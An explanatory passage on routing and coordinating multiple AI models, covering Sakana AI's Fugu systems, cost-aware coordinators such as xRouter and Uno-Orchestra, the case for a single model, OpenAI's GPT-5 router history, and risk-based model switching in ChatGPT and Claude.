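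Those scores come from tests in which every model could use its maximum amount of reasoning. In a second, controlled comparison on three of the benchmarks, the Conductor's average was 9.6 points above the best worker's. But the workers evidently had much smaller token budgets there, because GPT-5's score on a mathematics competition fell from 90.8% to 46.7%. With full budgets, the Conductor's lead on the same three benchmarks was 4.3 points. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra computation in several calls rather than from specialisation. Only comparisons that give the Conductor and the workers the same amount of computation can settle this.

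Comparing two Conductors gives better evidence that the instructions matter. A version with 3 billion parameters learned to use the same mix of workers as the 7-billion version but scored lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger Conductor's better instructions. A group of weaker models can also outperform a stronger one. After extra training with random subsets of the pool, the Conductor beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% in the controlled setting while using only models with downloadable weights.

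### TRINITY's three roles

The Conductor normally writes its whole workflow before any worker starts, so it cannot adjust the workflow to an unexpected result. One remedy is to let it name itself as a worker, so that it can read the first answer and write a second workflow. This raised its average score in the controlled comparison from 61.9 to 63.0.

*TRINITY* (2025), also from Sakana AI, describes a coordinator that makes one decision at a time. At each turn, it picks a model from the pool and assigns it one of three roles:

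- A thinker analyses the work so far and returns a plan, a way to split the problem or a critique of a partial solution.
- A worker, in a narrower sense than usual, acts on the task directly to move it towards a solution.
- A verifier checks whether the accumulated solution is correct, complete and responsive to the question.

The coordinator saves the key information from each turn, and the process stops when a verifier accepts the solution. An easy question might need only a worker and a verifier. On a harder one, the verifier might reject the first solution, after which a thinker suggests a new approach and another worker tries it.

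The verifier has the same job as the checker in a cascade, and it too can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Using a different model from the one that produced the answer may help, since it is less likely to repeat the mistake it should catch. The coordinator does not need to be able to solve the problem itself. According to *TRINITY*, it can be less capable than the models it directs, so it can be small and cheap to run.

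### How Fugu picks a worker

In June 2026, Sakana AI released two products based on this research. Each looks like a single model to the customer. Fugu builds on TRINITY and is meant for everyday use, while Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor and is meant for the hardest problems.

Fugu drops TRINITY's roles and sends each input to one worker, so it works more like a router than a coordinator. In a long task, though, every step is a new input, and Fugu can pick a different worker each time.

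The coordinator chooses a worker without writing any text. When a language model reads a request, it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what it has read. Normally the model uses the hidden state to predict the next token. Sakana AI added a small component, called a selection head, that uses the hidden state to score each worker instead. The system can then pass the request on with little delay.

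Training had two stages. For the first, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on a large collection of questions with known answers and calculated each worker's average score on each question. A formula called a softmax turned these averages into target probabilities:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*r*ⱼ / *τ*) / Σₖ exp(*r*ₖ / *τ*)

Here *r*ⱼ is worker *j*'s average score, and *τ* (tau) controls how strongly the targets favour the best worker. Suppose three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on a question. If *τ* is 0.1, their targets are 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%. Training adjusts the selection head until its probabilities are close to the targets. A label that named only the best worker would give the other two the same target of 0%, although one scores nearly as well as the best.

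Scores on single questions miss some important differences. Sakana AI found that some models were good at proposing plans but less reliable at using tools and editing files. The second stage therefore used complete tasks from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and improved Fugu by evolutionary search:

1. The software makes many copies of Fugu's trainable settings, each with small random changes.
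2. Each copy chooses the workers for a set of complete tasks, and the software records how often it succeeds.
3. The software averages the settings of the most successful copies, giving more weight to the better ones, and starts the next round from the result.

This method does not require judging each choice of worker, which is useful because it is often unclear which of dozens of steps made a task succeed. The search is practical because Fugu has very few trainable parameters, which are in the selection head and some scaling factors inside the underlying model.

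Neither training stage takes price into account. In the second, the reward is 1 if Fugu completes the task and 0 if not, however much the workers cost. Frequent switching between workers also loses the discount on cached input, and nothing in this training discourages such switching. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, Fugu alternated between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using Opus at critical points in debugging. It scored 80.2%, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5 and 74.6% for Opus.

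### How Fugu-Ultra keeps workers apart

Fugu-Ultra writes workflows of up to five steps and was trained through reinforcement learning with the same reward rule as the Conductor. Its workers can also use tools, which causes a new problem that Sakana AI calls "orchestration collapse". If later workers can see everything the first one did, they tend to continue with the same approach and contribute little.

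To prevent it, Fugu-Ultra isolates the workers within each workflow, so that each one sees only its own actions and the results on its access list. Workers can also see the tool use from earlier workflows in the conversation, so they don't have to find the same files again whenever the user sends a new message. This design is consistent with Ganz and colleagues' finding that strong models did better when they took over a weaker model's edited files without the reasoning behind the edits.

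Sakana AI describes how isolation helped fix a bug in the access-control software Teleport, which returned an error when a user added another device for one-time passwords. Opus traced the error through the server code but did not find the cause. GPT started afresh and found that the fault was in the user's program, where two operations interfered with each other. Opus then wrote the fix.

In another example, Fugu-Ultra gave Gemini and GPT the same question about a video game, and each answered independently. They made different mistakes, and a second copy of Gemini combined the correct parts into a correct answer. Even an oracle choosing between the two attempts would have failed. These examples are selected successes, so they don't show how often combining wrong answers produces a right one.

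### Fugu's results

Sakana AI names three of the workers in Fugu's pool: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The table compares the two Fugu models with the best of these three on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best named worker | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Long software tasks | 69.2 (Opus) | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 78.2 (GPT) | 80.2 | 82.1 |
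| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 88.5 (Gemini) | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Harder competitive programming | 88.4 (GPT) | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 49.8 (Opus) | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Understanding charts | 84.2 (Opus) | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.3 (Gemini) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 58.9 (Gemini) | 60.1 | 58.7 |
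| τ³ Banking | Customer service conversations | 20.6 (Opus and GPT) | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning | Reasoning over long documents | 74.3 (GPT) | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MRCRv2 | Finding details in long texts | 94.8 (GPT) | 86.6 | 93.6 |

Fugu-Ultra beats the best named worker on seven benchmarks, ties on one and trails on three. Its largest leads, of 2.4 to 4.7 points, are in programming and command-line work. Its 0.2-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam equals about five of the 2,500 questions.

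Across the 11 benchmarks, GPT-5.5, the best single model, averages 70.5 and Fugu-Ultra averages 74.4. Using the best named worker for each benchmark would average 72.8, so an operator could get more than half of Fugu-Ultra's lead from a short list of which model to use for which kind of work. Only the remaining lead of about 1.5 points requires a finer choice of model or dividing the task. Fugu averages 71.9, which is better than any one worker but worse than the short list.

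Most of Fugu's shortfall comes from two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 59.0, ten points below Opus and almost the same as GPT-5.5's 58.6. Sending every task to Opus would apparently have scored much higher. Some of this gap may be due to differences in testing, since Anthropic reported Opus's score and Sakana AI measured Fugu's with test software it chose. Fugu also scored 8.2 points below GPT-5.5 on MRCRv2.

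The same problem affects most of the table. The workers' scores come wholly or partly from their developers on six benchmarks and from outside leaderboards on four. Sakana AI ran all three workers itself only on LiveCodeBench Pro, though it also ran Opus on CharXiv Reasoning. These mixed sources could bias the comparison in either direction. Developers may use test software that suits their models, which would favour the workers. But Sakana AI corrected faults in its LiveCodeBench and SciCode tests that had made some valid programs fail. If the leaderboards did not make the same corrections, the comparison on those tests would favour Fugu-Ultra, whose largest lead is on LiveCodeBench.

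Sakana AI avoided this problem in a test called AutoResearch by running every system under the same conditions. Each system carried out 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model, and Sakana AI repeated the test three times. The score was how well the small model predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the next best system 0.9781. This difference of 0.0007 is much smaller than the standard deviation of Fugu-Ultra's three runs (0.0019), so the test does not show that Fugu-Ultra is better.

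The gap was larger in a test where each system wrote a program to work out the reading order of characters scattered across 25 old Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 and the best single model's scored 0.642. However, each system improved its program by repeatedly scoring it against an expert's reading order, apparently for the same 25 letters used in the final score. The scores may therefore reflect how closely the programs were fitted to those letters more than how well they would work on new ones.

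The technical report gives no cost per task, so it is impossible to judge whether Fugu-Ultra is worth using. Fugu-Ultra can call a worker up to five times per request, and in longer tasks each worker can use tools any number of times. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, a gain of 3.9 percentage points over GPT-5.5 is worth about 2 cents per task, and Fugu-Ultra would be the better choice only if its extra calls cost less than that. For a programming task worth $100, the limit would be $3.90.

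Besides better answers, Sakana AI argues in its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, that a coordinator reduces dependence on any one supplier. If a provider withdraws a model, as happened when export controls restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, Fugu can use others. The quality of the service still depends on which models remain, and all three named worker models come from American companies. However, Fugu-Ultra outscored both restricted models on GPQA Diamond without using either, which also matters for proposals to limit individual models.

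### Coordinators trained to save money

Other researchers have put cost into the reward. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters that can answer a question itself or call models from a pool of 12. Its reward is

success × (*K* − *λC*),

where success is 1 or 0, *K* is a fixed bonus, *C* is the cost of all calls and *λ* sets the penalty for spending. A wrong answer earns nothing, however cheap it is, so the coordinator cannot earn a reward just by saving money.

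On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, xRouter scored 83% at 0.32 cents per question. With GPT-5 as the coordinator instead, the score was 84% at 2.9 cents. The much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 82% at 0.18 cents in the same role, so most of the saving did not require a specially trained coordinator.

xRouter compares less well with single models. GPT-5-mini alone beat xRouter's middle setting on five of six benchmarks, at about the same cost or less. On GPQA Diamond, for example, GPT-5-mini scored 76.8% and xRouter 71.7%, at almost identical cost. The exception was LiveCodeBench, where xRouter scored 67.7% and GPT-5-mini 28.3%, but the single models' scores on that benchmark look unreliable. GPT-5 scored only 17.6%, while Nielsen and colleagues report that it scored 82.9% on a later version of the benchmark.

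Qian and colleagues are unusually open about what did not work:

- They hoped that xRouter would learn to switch models after seeing intermediate results, use several in parallel, or have them refine each other's work. It learned to analyse the question, pick a model and format the response.
- A 3-billion-parameter version of the underlying model failed to learn the job. So did a newer 4-billion-parameter model, which kept trying to solve problems itself.
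- Raising the cost penalty did not always lower the cost. On one mathematics test, the middle penalty led to higher spending than the lowest one.
- A larger pool did not reliably help. When it did improve the scores, costs rose too, because xRouter picked stronger models.

Qian and colleagues conclude that a single capable model may be the better choice for many applications, once the work of running and monitoring a multi-model system is included. Their coordinator's failure to learn complex strategies is weaker evidence against coordinators in general, because they had restricted simultaneous and chained calls to control cost and delay, which may have left it little opportunity to discover such strategies. They suggest showing a coordinator examples of complex workflows before reinforcement learning begins.

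Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, trained a coordinator in two stages. It first learned to imitate 61,201 successful examples from stronger coordinators. The stronger coordinators answered directly in about a sixth of these examples. In half, they split the question into independent parts for workers to do in parallel, and most of the rest proceeded one step at a time. The coordinator was then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,976 harder questions. Imitation raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 48.1% to 61.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 77.0%.

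In Uno-Orchestra's reward, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.1*c*, where *c* is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, for having a well-formed plan. Correctness therefore matters far more than cost. If we ignore the small reward for wrong answers, switching from the cheapest approach to the most expensive is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 80% to at least 89%.

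During training, the software identified the workers to the coordinator only by anonymous labels, which it reshuffled for each task, so the coordinator had to choose among them by their results. When Cui and colleagues revealed the models' names to an earlier version, accuracy rose by less than a point in each field, but the cost per question rose from 16 cents to 82 cents, evidently because the coordinator had started to favour expensive models by name.

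Cui and colleagues compared Uno-Orchestra with 22 alternatives, including xRouter and two systems that divide tasks but have no explicit cost term in their design. Of these two, AgentOrchestra uses a hierarchy of agents, and AOrchestra automatically creates new agents for subtasks.

| System | Average score on 13 benchmarks | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Uno-Orchestra | 77.0% | $0.10 |
| AgentOrchestra | 66.2% | $1.21 |
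| AOrchestra | 62.7% | $0.99 |
| xRouter | 53.0% | $0.25 |

Uno-Orchestra's advantage over xRouter was largest on tasks that need many steps. On SWE-bench, it solved 81.8% of the software problems, while xRouter solved 24.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Uno-Orchestra scored 91.8% and xRouter scored 84.1%. AgentOrchestra did slightly better than Uno-Orchestra on SWE-bench and on GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, but cost much more.

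The most important comparison is with a single strong model, Claude Opus, which scored 74.3% at $5.58 per question on a slightly different average. Uno-Orchestra's lead in accuracy is therefore small, and its main benefit is a cost about 55 times lower. That ratio is hard to trust, because Cui and colleagues report an average context of only about 1,850 tokens for Opus. This would imply a price of about $3,000 per million tokens, so the context figure must leave out most of the billed text.

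Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, propose a compromise between planning everything in advance and deciding one step at a time. Their coordinator sets a milestone, plans the subtasks needed to reach it and runs the independent ones in parallel. It then looks at the results before setting the next milestone. Training uses separate rewards for success, cost and valid plans. To calculate the cost reward, the software goes back to a decision, tries several alternatives from the same point and compares what each one costs:

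cost reward = (average cost of the alternatives − cost of this one) / standard deviation of the costs

An expensive decision early in a task therefore does not count against a sensible one made later.

With GPT-5-mini as the worker model, E³-ORCH scored 45.7% on GAIA, compared with 29.1% for a single GPT-5-mini agent with tools and 43.1% for the best competing coordinator. Saving money did not appear to reduce quality. When Liu and colleagues removed the cost reward, token costs rose by 24% to 82%, and average scores fell slightly in all three groups of tasks. These costs count only the text that workers write, weighted by price, and leave out the text they read, which can make up most of the bill when a coordinator passes long results from one worker to another.

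## The case for using one strong model

When several models share a task, each has to pass on what the others need to know, and some of that information can get lost. People who favour a single strong model think that this loss, together with the work of running a more complicated system, usually outweighs the benefits of specialisation. Their best-known advocate is Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. His *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (2025) argues that developers should by default let one agent make all the decisions in a task.

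### Keeping the whole context

Yan gives the example of a user asking for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game where the player steers a bird between green pipes. A coordinator asks one agent for the background and another for the bird. The first misreads its instructions and produces scenery from Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third agent has to combine the two. Giving both agents the original request would help, but in a real product that request may follow a long conversation and several searches, any of which could affect what it means. Yan therefore recommends that agents share the full record of their work.

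Even a shared record is not enough if agents work at the same time. Every action involves unstated decisions, such as which visual style to use or how to handle an unusual input, and two agents that cannot see each other's work may decide differently. The simplest remedy is to use one agent that works step by step and can see everything done so far. For tasks whose history is too long for a model to read at once, Yan suggests adding a second model that only condenses that history. Cognition trained a small model to do this.

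Yan's strongest evidence is that developers tried splitting code edits between two models and mostly abandoned the approach. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misinterpreted slightly ambiguous descriptions. By mid-2025, it was more common for a single model to decide on the edit and make it.

This is an argument against using multiple agents, even copies of one model. It applies much more to coordinators than to routers, which give the whole request to one model. It is supported by examples, not measurements. Ganz and colleagues did measure handovers and found that strong models do better without a weaker model's reasoning, which is evidence against always sharing the full record.

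### Cognition's change of position

Ten months later, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition was using several agents together successfully, as long as only one wrote code and the others gave advice.

One such adviser reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it has seen none of Devin's earlier work. Yan explains that models make worse decisions as the text they must consider gets longer, and a reviewer that starts afresh avoids hours of accumulated material. Devin then uses its fuller knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which reported bugs to fix. Yan doesn't say how many reports were false alarms, or how many of the bugs Devin would have found by rechecking its own work.

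In another experiment, Cognition's small, fast model SWE-1.5 could ask the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help, but it was poor at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. Pairing Claude and GPT models would save less money but worked better, with real gains on the hardest problems, because some models are better at debugging and others at writing tests.

Yan still considers large groups of agents that negotiate freely among themselves "mostly a distraction". Devin can now manage other copies of Devin on larger projects, but Yan says making them work coherently took more effort than Cognition expected. His position is now closer to the case for coordinators than it was in the 2025 essay, but he still holds that parallel agents should not make conflicting changes.

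### Testing and finding faults

A single model is also easier to test. If a routed system gives a bad answer, the router may have picked the wrong model, or the right model may have made a mistake. In a cascade, the checker may also have accepted an answer it should have rejected. If each model gets a successor every three months, an operator with one model has four updates a year to test, while an operator with four models has sixteen, any of which may change which model the router should pick.

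Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Anyscale, argues that combined systems have an advantage because their operators can upgrade one part without disturbing the rest (Goldman, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, *Fortune*, 2025).

Using one model does not guarantee that its behaviour stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026. It meant to change only the two lower settings, but it also reduced the "Extended" setting and restored it 25 days later. In the meantime, users who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it, although the model's name and their settings had not changed.

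### A reasoning setting in place of a router

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. More reasoning usually helps with hard problems, but it takes time, and the operator pays for the extra tokens. A setting for reasoning effort controls how much the model writes, so one model can answer quickly or work through a problem more carefully.

The cost of a single model's answer can vary widely with the amount of reasoning. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, a 300-token answer costs 0.3 cents. If the model first writes 9,700 tokens of reasoning, the same answer costs 10 cents, or 33 times as much. An operator can therefore save a lot by limiting reasoning on easy questions, without adding a second model. Staying with one model also preserves the discount on cached input and avoids sudden changes of style. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI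 improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*, OpenAI wants quick and deep answers to feel as if they come from one model, not two with different tones.

The main objection is that lowering the effort doesn't lower the price per token. A million 300-token answers from Sol cost $3,000 in output, even with no reasoning. GPT-6 Luna would write them for $150. An operator with a large volume of easy work would miss most of the possible saving by adjusting only the reasoning setting. R2-Router combines the two methods by picking both a model and a token budget.

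The model, a router or the user also has to choose the setting. The model can make part of the choice itself, as with GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, which OpenAI described as using "light adaptive reasoning" on tougher questions. OpenAI has also tried leaving the choice to a router and to the user.

### The GPT-5 router

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI designed GPT-5 to make the choice for them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the system had a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on data about when users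 switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models took over. OpenAI already planned to replace this arrangement with a single model "in the near future".

Goldman reports that after the launch, users objected to losing control and older models they liked, and developers complained of worse performance. OpenAI said within days that it had fixed faults in the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, suspected that the system sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and combined contradictory answers, but could not confirm it. Even a specialist could not tell from the outside which part had failed. William Falcon, the head of the company Lightning AI, blamed the model instead, saying that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

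Some users also suspected OpenAI of using the router to save money by sending costly requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) record how the company gradually gave the choice back to users:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 launches with automatic routing as the default |
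| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and GPT-4o returns for paying users |
| 17 September 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business users can choose how long GPT-5 Thinking reasons |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for users of the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan |
| 17 March 2026 | For paying users, automatic switching becomes an option in a settings menu |
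| 6 August 2026 | Plus and Pro users get a slider that sets how much GPT-5.6 Sol thinks |
| 14 September 2026 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for Plus and Pro users, except for safety purposes |

The August 2026 update gave Plus and Pro users quick answers and deeper reasoning from the same model, a year after OpenAI announced its plan to combine them. GPT-6 followed in October and lets paying users choose among up to five levels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers the first four, from Instant to Extra High, while the fifth, Pro, uses the larger GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users get the smaller Luna model and can press a "Think" button for harder questions. ChatGPT Business still has a setting that lets the system add reasoning automatically. GPT-6 can also begin its answer while still reasoning and add to it later, which shortens the wait.

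OpenAI replaced most of its router with a reasoning setting, but it still uses different models for different plans and for the hardest work.

WIRED's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) reported that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. That doesn't show that the router chose badly. A likely reason for the drop is delay, since OpenAI later shortened its models' reasoning because users preferred faster responses. WIRED also reported that the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported a rise from 7% to 24% among Plus users. These increases don't fit well with the suspicion that OpenAI built the router mainly to save money. None of these figures shows whether the router improved the answers.

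OpenAI said it removed automatic switching for free users "to maximize choice". But fewer than 1% of them had used reasoning models before OpenAI introduced the router. If most leave the setting alone again, many hard questions will get a quick answer from a small model. The Decoder argued that OpenAI should have taught users why a slower answer can be better. A reasoning setting works best for people who know which of their questions are hard, and a programmer testing an agent is more likely to know this than a casual user.

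### New models and uneven skills

A carefully tuned pool of models can go out of date quickly. Between August 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI released seven new versions of its main models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6, or about one every two months. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialized for programming. Four weeks later it released GPT-5.4, a general model with the same coding skills, which removed much of the reason to route between a programming model and a general one.

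Sakana AI's Fugu-Ultra had one of its larger leads over single models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but in the summer it launched, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had set a new record on that benchmark. Even if Sol only matched Fugu-Ultra, customers could get the same result without a coordinator.

New models can also reduce costs. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed its predecessor o3 while using 50% to 80% fewer output tokens. At the same price per token, that would cut output costs by about as much as many routers do.

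Supporters of pools can reply that their systems improve too, because they can add the new model. This takes only an edit to a file in Garg and colleagues' router, but a coordinator trained on particular workers may need retraining.

They can also point out that models still differ in what they do well. Nishihara told *Fortune* that it is hard to build one model that is best at everything, and Yan's experience with Claude and GPT supports this. A small specialized model can be enough for a narrow job. Cognition reports that its bug-detection model matches Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's own tests while running about ten times as fast. Users' preferences also differ. After the GPT-5 launch, the programmer Simon Willison quoted someone who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and roleplay, and for whom a stronger coding model was no substitute.

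In 2025, Jiaxuan You also told *Fortune* to expect more routing because single models were reaching a plateau. The prediction of a plateau has held up poorly. By April 2026, Yan was writing that "scaling is back" as developers moved to larger models. But Yan also expected the best models to become too expensive for most everyday tasks, which strengthens the economic case for using a cheaper model alongside them.

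Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, predicted that developers would alternate between routing among specialised models and merging them into one. OpenAI's recent products fit that pattern. While OpenAI was replacing its router, it introduced an "ultra" mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that delegates work to other agents. In October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Pro so that several agents can work on parts of a task in parallel.

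### Dependence on one supplier

An operator that relies on a single model has a serious problem if the supplier withdraws it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5. The models did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A company that had built its product around Fable 5 had to use something else for almost three weeks.

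A pool of models offers some protection, but less if they all come from companies under the same government. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI had staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Customers who wanted to replace Fable 5 with OpenAI's newest model could therefore also have faced a delay.

An operator can protect itself against a model's withdrawal without a router by using one model for everything and keeping another supplier's model in reserve. It needs to test the reserve model regularly on its own tasks, because instructions written for one model may work poorly with another. A reserve model with downloadable weights, running on the operator's own computers, would remain available even if its developer stopped offering it. The operator would still have to test two models, but it would not need to choose between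 them for every request.

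## The case for changing models when a request looks risky

Some researchers and companies think a router should consider risk as well as skill and price, because the best model for ordinary work is not always the safest for a dangerous or delicate request. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* ranks 12 models with downloadable weights by utility (how well they answer ordinary requests) and by security (how reliably they refuse harmful requests and resist malicious instructions). Foundation-Sec-8B, a model specialised for cybersecurity, came first in security but ninth in utility, while Qwen3.5-27B came fourth in utility and ninth in security.

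Mistakes also differ in how much damage they do. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, imagine an assistant that receives three requests one morning: to rewrite a meeting note, to look up a supplier's current return policy, and to carry out an action on a customer's account. They argue that a router is also a safety policy, because it determines how much skill and checking each request gets. It should therefore weigh the consequences of an error and not only its probability. They define the value of a system, per request, as

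value = *U* − *λ* × (computing + retries + human review + Σ *p*ₖ × *L*ₖ)

Here *U* is the value of the tasks the system completes correctly, *p*ₖ is the chance of failure type *k*, and *L*ₖ is the damage that failure does. Suppose a strong model costs 10 cents more per request than a cheap one and makes two fewer errors per 100 requests. If a badly rewritten note wastes 50 cents of someone's time, avoiding those errors saves only 1 cent per request, so the cheap model is better. If an error sends a $200 refund to the wrong person, avoiding those errors saves $4 per request, so the strong model is well worth the extra 10 cents. A router that uses only difficulty to choose a model could miss this difference in potential damage.

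Some harms, such as a severe medical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, cannot defensibly be assigned a monetary value. Abbas and colleagues leave these harms out of the sum and cap their probability instead, so no saving can justify exceeding the cap. A strict cap is hard to verify, however, because an operator would need about 30,000 representative tests with no failures to be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 requests.

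ChatGPT and Claude both change models when a request looks risky, but in opposite directions. ChatGPT sends messages with signs of acute distress to a model that OpenAI expects to handle them better. This suits users in distress because the harm comes from bad answers, so the best model is the safest. Claude sends requests about hacking and dangerous biology to a less capable model, which makes sense because better answers would be more useful in an attack. Suppose a strong model complies with 1% of attempts at misuse and a weaker model with 5%, but the strong model's help is 20 times as harmful. The strong model then does four times as much harm per attempt (1% × 20 = 0.2, compared with 5% × 1 = 0.05), even though it refuses more reliably.

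### Signs of distress in ChatGPT

In September 2025, a month after launching the GPT-5 router, OpenAI announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

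By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system routes each message separately, so a switch away from the user's usual model is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

On 3 October, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's router to send messages that show signs of distress to GPT-5 Instant, the default model, if the user had selected automatic routing or a model without reasoning. OpenAI had retrained Instant with guidance from mental health experts and reported that it now handled these messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking, which takes longer to reply.

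OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's guidelines became less common in real use than they were with the mid-August version of GPT-5. The estimated reduction was about 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and in those about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% in those showing emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI also ran automated tests on deliberately difficult conversations, more than 1,000 of each kind, and asked clinicians to compare the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o.

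| Kind of conversation | August GPT-5: acceptable answers | October GPT-5: acceptable answers | Clinicians' ratings: undesired answers compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |

Most of this improvement came from updating the model, not from switching between models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) identifies the August and October models as two versions of GPT-5 Instant, so the first two columns of scores compare the earlier version with the later one. Routing may have contributed to the fall in poor responses about self-harm, since OpenAI credits "additional safeguards" as well as the new model.

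The clinicians' ratings are more relevant to the value of switching. A user who had chosen GPT-4o and then showed signs of distress would get an answer from GPT-5, which gave roughly 40% to 50% fewer undesired answers on hard cases. Clinicians did not always agree on what counted as a good answer, though, with agreement ranging from 71% to 77%.

Once the default model handles distress well, most users have little to gain from a switch. OpenAI reduced the need further when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but it has kept automatic switching for safety. One argument for a separate model is that training for sensitive conversations might make a general model worse at something else. The addendum contains weak evidence of this. Instant's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44% between the two versions, though a difference that small could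 easily have another cause.

Cost is hardly an obstacle to using a better model for these messages, because they are so rare. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, suicidal thinking in 0.05% and heightened emotional attachment in 0.03%. Even if a specialised model cost ten times as much as the default, sending it all of these messages would raise the total bill by less than 1%. Identifying the messages is harder, and OpenAI accepts some false positives to miss fewer of them.

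Judging each message separately can also miss danger that builds up gradually. A question about a medicine may look ordinary if the system doesn't know that the user mentioned suicide an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy that, like the company's October 2025 changes, relies mainly on giving the answering model better training and more information. The information comes from "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant on risks spread across several conversations, the updates improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

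### How Claude's fallback works

Anthropic introduced its fallback in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use. Guard classifiers checked each request because the model was skilled in hacking and biology. Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

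Anthropic considered falling back to Opus 4.8 much better for users than refusing, since Opus 4.8 was also highly capable. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions at launch involved a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the fallback also let the company release Fable weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for more precise classifiers. Anthropic started by blocking almost all biology requests, which let it narrow the block while people used Fable for other work. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

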